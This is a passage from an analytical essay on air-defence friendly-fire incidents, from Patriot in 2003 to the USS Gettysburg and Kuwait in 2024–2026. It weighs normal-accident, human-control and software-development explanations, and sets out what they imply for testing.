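Read strictly, these rules would have prohibited much of what went wrong before 2003. The Army had assumed, without testing it, that operators would catch classification errors, whereas the directive requires testers to consider failures between people and machines. But it does not specify how many friendly aircraft a realistic test needs, how many transponders should fail, or what rate of wrong engagements is acceptable. An official could call a test realistic whether it had 28 friendly presentations or 4,000. It is also unclear whether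 a change of procedure would trigger a new test. In March 2003, for example, commanders made launcher status the final barrier to an automatic shot without changing any software.

Hawley doubted that such policies make much difference. He writes that for about 20 years before his memoir, systems like Patriot had been under a similar legal requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users claimed to meet it even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He was writing about the period before the 2023 revision, but "appropriate levels" of judgement is also open to interpretation. Testers could make that standard more definite by measuring how often crews stop a wrong engagement.

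### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024 an American air defence crew again mistook a friendly F/A-18 for a missile, this time at sea. Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December (22 December local time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships. Seck (2025) reported in *Five minutes of chaos*, based on the Navy's investigation, that the cruiser shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets and narrowly missed another. Both airmen ejected and were rescued, one with minor injuries, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

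Task & Purpose reports that the jets were returning from strikes in Yemen and that the Gettysburg's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Cruise missiles are harder than ballistic missiles to distinguish from aircraft. As with the Tornado, the route home also made the jets look like a threat, because a jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ships around it.

The crew had reason to expect missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the strike group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and had launched its first attack on the Houthis hours before. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. According to the Navy's summary, quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack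 drones. Real missiles therefore made up a much larger share of the traffic than they had in Iraq, and a missile label was more likely to be correct.

Seck writes that the investigators found the incident entirely avoidable. The U.S. Navy named three contributing factors in its summary: the cruiser and the rest of the strike group had not trained together enough, the strike group lacked cohesion, and sailors aboard the cruiser had not challenged one another's mistakes forcefully enough.

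Equipment had also failed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes frequent losses of Link 16, the data link through which the ships and aircraft shared positions. Old IFF returns stayed on the displays. Information from Mode 5, a newer kind of IFF, was missing from them, so it could not help the people deciding whether to fire. IFF replies also failed to match up with the tracks in the system that pools radar data from different ships and aircraft. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

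The Marine Corps Times version of Seck's article (2025) says that a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had called a cruise missile. Someone in the air then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Over the next few minutes, word spread that this might be friendly fire, but nobody gave an order. The Navy relieved the cruiser's captain in January 2025.

The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser, with the kind of combat information center that the Army had taken as a model for Patriot. Its full team, connected to other ships, still made the mistake when the data links and IFF were unreliable. Two people in a cabin would probably have done worse with the same faults, so the mistake does not discredit the Army's idea. But tests with working data links would leave out the situation in which such a center is most likely to fail.

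### The F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, local time, friendly fire destroyed three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait during the American campaign against Iran. All six aircrew ejected safely. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti "air defenses" had mistakenly shot the jets down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation.

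"Air defenses" could mean missile batteries or fighters, and reports disagreed about which had fired. People at first blamed ground-based missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with early reports of the incident, then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. The War Zone thought this account fitted the visible damage to one jet but could not confirm it.

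New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said on 5 March that the "general consensus" pointed instead to a Patriot operated by Kuwait, but gave no evidence for that consensus. The article also questioned how Patriot's software could confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, since the two look so different to sensors. That difference does not settle whether a Patriot was responsible, because in 2003 a false track may have caused a Patriot to fire at a nonexistent missile and hit an F/A-18.

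Later reports did not resolve the disagreement. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired. Janes, a defence publisher, still called that account uncorroborated in an article published after mid-June. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without naming a shooter or a weapon.

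A newspaper cited people with knowledge of the early findings as saying that a fighter was responsible, and the damage to one jet seems consistent with that. The evidence that a Patriot was responsible is weaker. Unless an official investigation finds that a Patriot fired, the incident should not count as evidence about Patriot's software or its tests.

Another American jet went down on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command gave a preliminary explanation two days later, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot was in good condition, and it was still unclear whether a weapon had hit the F-16. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports the same preliminary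 finding, which attributes the loss to an aircraft rather than a ground-based battery.

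## Why a known fault reached the battlefield

Before the war, Patriot had misclassified tracks in operational tests and targeted friendly aircraft in exercises. Researchers have since offered four main explanations of why these warnings did not prevent the 2003 shootdowns. They disagree about whether anyone could have prevented the losses, and about whether the decisive mistakes happened in the control station or years earlier, when the Army and its contractors designed the software.

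### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow called a failure a "normal accident" when the structure of a system makes it inevitable. The danger is greatest when the system is complex, so its parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before people can step in.

The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

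In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a policy analyst who had worked on the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, applied Perrow's idea to Patriot. In his account, three independent safeguards failed in the Tornado shootdown: the software's identification of the target, IFF, and the person who had to approve the shot. He writes that the battery was in a semi-automatic mode, which fits the British finding that the crew launched the missile.

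However, the safeguards were not independent. The software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of an anti-radiation missile, so a silent transponder removed one safeguard and weakened another. Suppose that one friendly sortie in 200 has a silent transponder, that one in 20 descends in a way that matches the missile criteria, and that the software misclassifies only aircraft that do both:

1/200 × 1/20 = 1 sortie in 4,000

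An analyst who wrongly counted IFF as another independent safeguard would multiply by 1/200 again and get one in 800,000 instead of one in 4,000. Over 41,000 sorties, even one misclassified aircraft would then seem unlikely, when about ten should be expected.

Designers had built this link into the criteria and could have foreseen it, so the Tornado is a poor example of what Perrow meant. Scharre himself considers the IFF failure and the operators' excessive trust preventable, though perhaps not the misclassification. The British inquiry suggests the misclassification was preventable too, because the Board thought criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much tighter.

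The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory better. Interference between radars probably created the false track, and once the tactical director had ordered the launchers to ready, nobody had to approve the shot. An operator could still have stopped the engagement or aborted the missiles in flight, but only by recognising the mistake within seconds. However, crews had seen false tracks before the invasion, so they were no longer a surprise by 2 April. Scharre thinks the cause "was rare enough that it likely would not have happened again". But if Riggs was right that there were hundreds of false missile tracks, they were common, even though they rarely led to a launch.

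Scharre concludes that human operators are valuable because they can stop identical batteries, which share the same software faults, from all repeating the same mistake. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes. On 2 April, for example, Alpha Battery's officers doubted a missile label like those other operators accepted.

### Misplaced trust and the "irreversible waterfall"

Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, meaning inevitable ones, and they did not surprise him. He writes that specialists in human performance can predict what kinds of error a system will produce, though not when or how often. Testers can therefore look for those kinds of error in advance.

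In Hawley's view, Patriot was in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. The software was not reliable enough to work alone, but it did so much of the work that crews lost the practice they needed to correct it.

Hawley contrasts Patriot units with "high-reliability organizations", which keep performing well despite complex and unpredictable work. His examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People there stay wary even when all seems well, and they look for small errors before these can grow. Hawley thought that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. The Army had reduced the crews' experience and training after the Gulf War of 1991.

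Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons, which he calls an "irreversible waterfall". Officials first write detailed requirements, then contractors develop the system, the military tests it, and soldiers receive it. Information passes only from earlier stages to later ones. Most of the serious evaluation happens just before officials must decide whether to continue, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything.

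Misplaced trust and limited expertise help explain why a crew fired at the Tornado after about a minute, and why an officer did not realise that readying the launchers would fire them. They do not explain the Tornado's silent transponder, the battery's missing IFF codes or the false track. High-reliability organisations are also hard to copy. Hawley notes that several had to build separate cultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations. The Army would probably have to build such a culture for Patriot.

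### Formal control without the means to use it

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, compared 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that an operator needs three things to have meaningful control over a weapon:

- an understanding of how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail
- an understanding of the surrounding situation
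- the ability to examine the system's judgement instead of simply accepting it

The Army had not taught its Patriot crews that the software could mistake a jet for a missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had poor links, which kept it from seeing the wider air picture, and only about a minute to decide. Bode and Watts, citing Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, report that the person who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

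The three conditions were also missing in the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director misjudged what his order would do, the radar aircraft's correct identification played no part in the decision, and the missiles launched before anyone except Alpha Battery had time to check the track's data.

This explanation fits both shootdowns and the near miss. But it better explains why nobody corrected the software's errors than why the software made them or why the Army had not fixed it. Bode and Watts suggest that decades of using automated air defences have gradually lowered what armed forces accept as an adequate role for the operator. They describe this as an unspoken norm, which is hard to test because nobody would have written it down. Their evidence is that armed forces changed some tactics after the accidents but did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation. Commanders who believed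 that only automated systems could stop ballistic missiles would have responded in the same way.

Patriot's classifier in 2003 used rules that people had written, although Bode and Watts write that the developers trained its algorithm on a data set that was too general. The Army therefore needed narrower rules for Iraq, and more data would have helped only if somebody had used it to rewrite the rules.

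Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) makes a similar argument about the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. A human operator had to confirm the machine's actions, and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible. By the time investigators discovered several dangerous software faults, the machine had given six overdoses, three of them fatal.

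### Software development that heard from users too late

Bode and Watts consider the operator's control at the moment of firing the most important kind of control. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead that officials and contractors make the most important safety decisions years before soldiers receive the software.

One of Ding's examples is from 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, when Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough for the error to matter. Anyone who knew how soldiers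 used Patriot in the field could have told them that crews did run it that long.

Under the waterfall model, users first try the system near the end of its development. Ding describes three ways in which this can cause accidents:

- Developers may design confusing controls and displays. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.
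- Developers may never learn about conditions that users take for granted, as happened before Dhahran.
- Users may report a danger only when it has become too late, too costly or too difficult to redesign the system.

### How Ding tests the theory

Ding uses process tracing, which means working out what evidence each explanation would leave and then looking for it in the history of a case. Ding applies the method to three accidents: the cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot incidents of 2003, and the destroyer John S. McCain colliding with a tanker in 2017. For comparison, Ding also examines a success, the evacuation of Kabul in 2021.

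Other scholars had treated the three accidents as typical results of complex software or badly trained operators. Ding chose them for that reason, since a theory passes a harder test if it can explain cases that seem to belong to its rivals. Ding also interviewed engineers and officials, because official inquiries into military accidents tend to avoid the design stage. The three explanations lead to different predictions:

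| | Software development | High-reliability organisations | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matters most | Contractors and senior procurement officials | The units that operate the system | The units that operate the system |
| When the key decisions happen | During contracting and the writing of requirements, often a decade or more earlier | After fielding, in training and daily operation | During design and after fielding |
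| How software contributes | Its developers did not act on users' feedback | Operators lack the training to manage it | It adds complexity and tight coupling |
| What sets off the accident | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | A mistake that operators allow to grow | A new and unexpected interaction |

Most accidents offer some support for all three explanations, so Ding looks for evidence that would support only the software-development one. Such evidence would be a known weakness that came from how the developers worked, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been overcome with more training. Ding also accepts, as weaker support, evidence that poor development created the complexity or left the operators unable to manage the risks.

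Ding concedes that the false tracks fit the normal-accident view better. Radars close together created false tracks when they followed the same aircraft, and developers would have struggled to discover this in advance. But Ding points out that false tracks played no part in the Tornado's loss, and argues that most of Patriot's identification problems were well known. The theory therefore depends mainly on the Tornado case.

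### How well the evidence supports Ding

Ding treats faulty IFF as central to the shootdowns and writes that Raytheon, Patriot's main manufacturer, developed the technology. Ding cites the Defense Science Board on IFF's poor performance, but the Board's public summary does not attribute it to Raytheon. In one of the shootdowns, the British Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the Patriot battery had no Mode 1 codes. Earlier feedback from soldiers to Patriot's programmers would not have fixed either problem.

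The broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles are better evidence for Ding. They were part of Patriot's software, and Ding argues that closer contact with users could have shown the designers that crews needed criteria they could adapt to the local threat. But the case does not fully meet Ding's standard, because training could also have helped. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. The British Board, however, concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

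Ding treats the Patriot incidents as a single case because they should all trace back to the same development process. This makes it easy to overlook that the two shootdowns began with different errors. Ding also counts the F-16 incident as Patriot friendly fire, although the F-16 did the firing. Including it raises the total to three of 12 engagements, or 25 per cent.

There is little evidence about how Patriot's developers worked. Ding writes that Raytheon followed the waterfall model and cites Hawley's 2017 memoir, but Hawley describes the model there as the Pentagon's usual practice and does not name Raytheon. Scharre and Bode and Watts also rely heavily on Hawley, so the four explanations agree partly because three of them draw on the fourth.

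Ding has much better evidence for the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, told Ding that he had pressed for the ship's display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that his managers had refused. The crew later reported that the climbing airliner was descending. Jaffe acknowledged that the managers had some good reasons, including limited space on the display. Ding presents no comparable record of a Patriot user asking for narrower missile criteria and a developer refusing.

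In a sentence from *Army of None* that Ding quotes, Scharre wrote that operational tests had revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but that nobody had corrected the problem or taught operators about it. If he was right, the Army's tests had pointed to the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew. In his 2007 report, Hawley wrote only that tests had shown misclassified tracks. Scharre used Hawley's reports and correspondence for his 2016 account, so his sentence may be a more specific restatement of Hawley's finding rather than separate evidence. Testers can also identify a risk without seeing the error happen.

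Patriot went through the waterfall process more than once. The Army held an operational test of one major software release in 1996 and of another in 2002. If testers found a fault too late to fix it in one release, officials could have made the repair a requirement for the next. Hawley writes that later upgrades did not fully deal with misclassification. This suggests that late feedback was not the only reason the fault persisted, and that the problem was technically difficult or the Army gave it a low priority.

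Kessel Run, a US Air Force software team that works closely with its users, had built the software that scheduled the Kabul evacuation flights. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The case supports Ding's general argument but provides little evidence about air defence, because scheduling software does not have to tell aircraft from missiles. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and not a safety record over several years.

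The choice of cases is also a problem. Suppose that 95 per cent of US military software came from waterfall projects and that the method had no effect on safety. There would still be an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) that three accidents picked at random all involved waterfall projects. To show that the waterfall method makes accidents more likely, a researcher would have to compare accident rates among systems built with and without it.

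Ding's more modest claim is better supported. Patriot's designers took automatic mode from a system with a very different task and gave operators few ways to influence an engagement. Those choices, made decades before the war, helped create both the tight coupling Scharre describes and the weak human control Bode and Watts describe.

### What the explanations imply for testing

If the shootdowns were normal accidents, more realistic tests would uncover some dangerous interactions but never all of them. Perrow thought that people must live with the remaining risk in some systems, shut them down or radically redesign them. The Army could also have limited how crews used Patriot, for instance by forbidding them to fire at a target only because the system had labelled it an anti-radiation missile. That rule would have saved the Tornado even if nobody had known what was wrong with the software.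 Against an enemy that had anti-radiation missiles, it would also have let some of them through.

Bode and Watts's three conditions could help the Army decide when to impose such limits. Testers could ask operators what each launcher command does in each mode, cut a battery's data link, and show crews wrong labels at a realistic pace. A crew that could not cope would need outside approval to fire. Hawley's explanation supports much the same tests, with more emphasis on unexpected events.

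Ding's remedy is to involve users early. A soldier who tries a prototype display sees the symbols but not the rules that produce them, so early trials would have exposed the broad criteria only if users could question those rules. An officer who had seen transponders fail in exercises might have asked how the software would classify a descending jet that did not reply, and the developers could then have simulated that case. Early trials would probably not have revealed the false tracks, which seem to have required several real radars operating near one another.

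No published reply seems to dispute Ding's Patriot case in detail. The most direct follow-up is a podcast, *Machine Failing* (2025), in which Rick Landgraf interviews Ding. Landgraf had given Ding feedback on the article, so the podcast is not an independent check. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) supports the broader argument. Its committee thinks the Pentagon can greatly improve how it develops software, and that users, not developers, determine whether software is fit for its purpose.

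Faster development would create more work for testers, however. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes a warship whose combat software the Navy updated at sea in 2024, and warns that such updates make quick and reliable testing more important. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 3,000 friendly flights without a misclassification. Repeating this for monthly releases would take 36,000 flights a year, nearly as many as the coalition flew in the whole Iraq campaign. Most would have to be simulated, and a simulator can miss faults such as interference between real radars.

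Finding a fault also helps only if somebody then fixes it:

chance that a test removes a fault = chance that it reveals the fault × chance that the Army then fixes it

If a test had a 45 per cent chance of revealing a classification fault and the Army fixed one in five of the faults found, it would fix the fault 9 per cent of the time. Doubling the test's chance of finding the fault would raise this to 18 per cent, while fixing four in five would raise it to 36 per cent.

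The Army had a history of going ahead despite bad test results. Ding quotes a statement, dated to 1983, in which congressional auditors found that the Army had "believed it necessary to proceed" with producing Patriot even though tests had identified major problems. A binding limit on wrong engagements would have made this harder, but it would also have delayed equipment that troops might urgently need. The Army had set such a limit for Patriot by 1996, but it fielded new software before testing whether the software met the limit.
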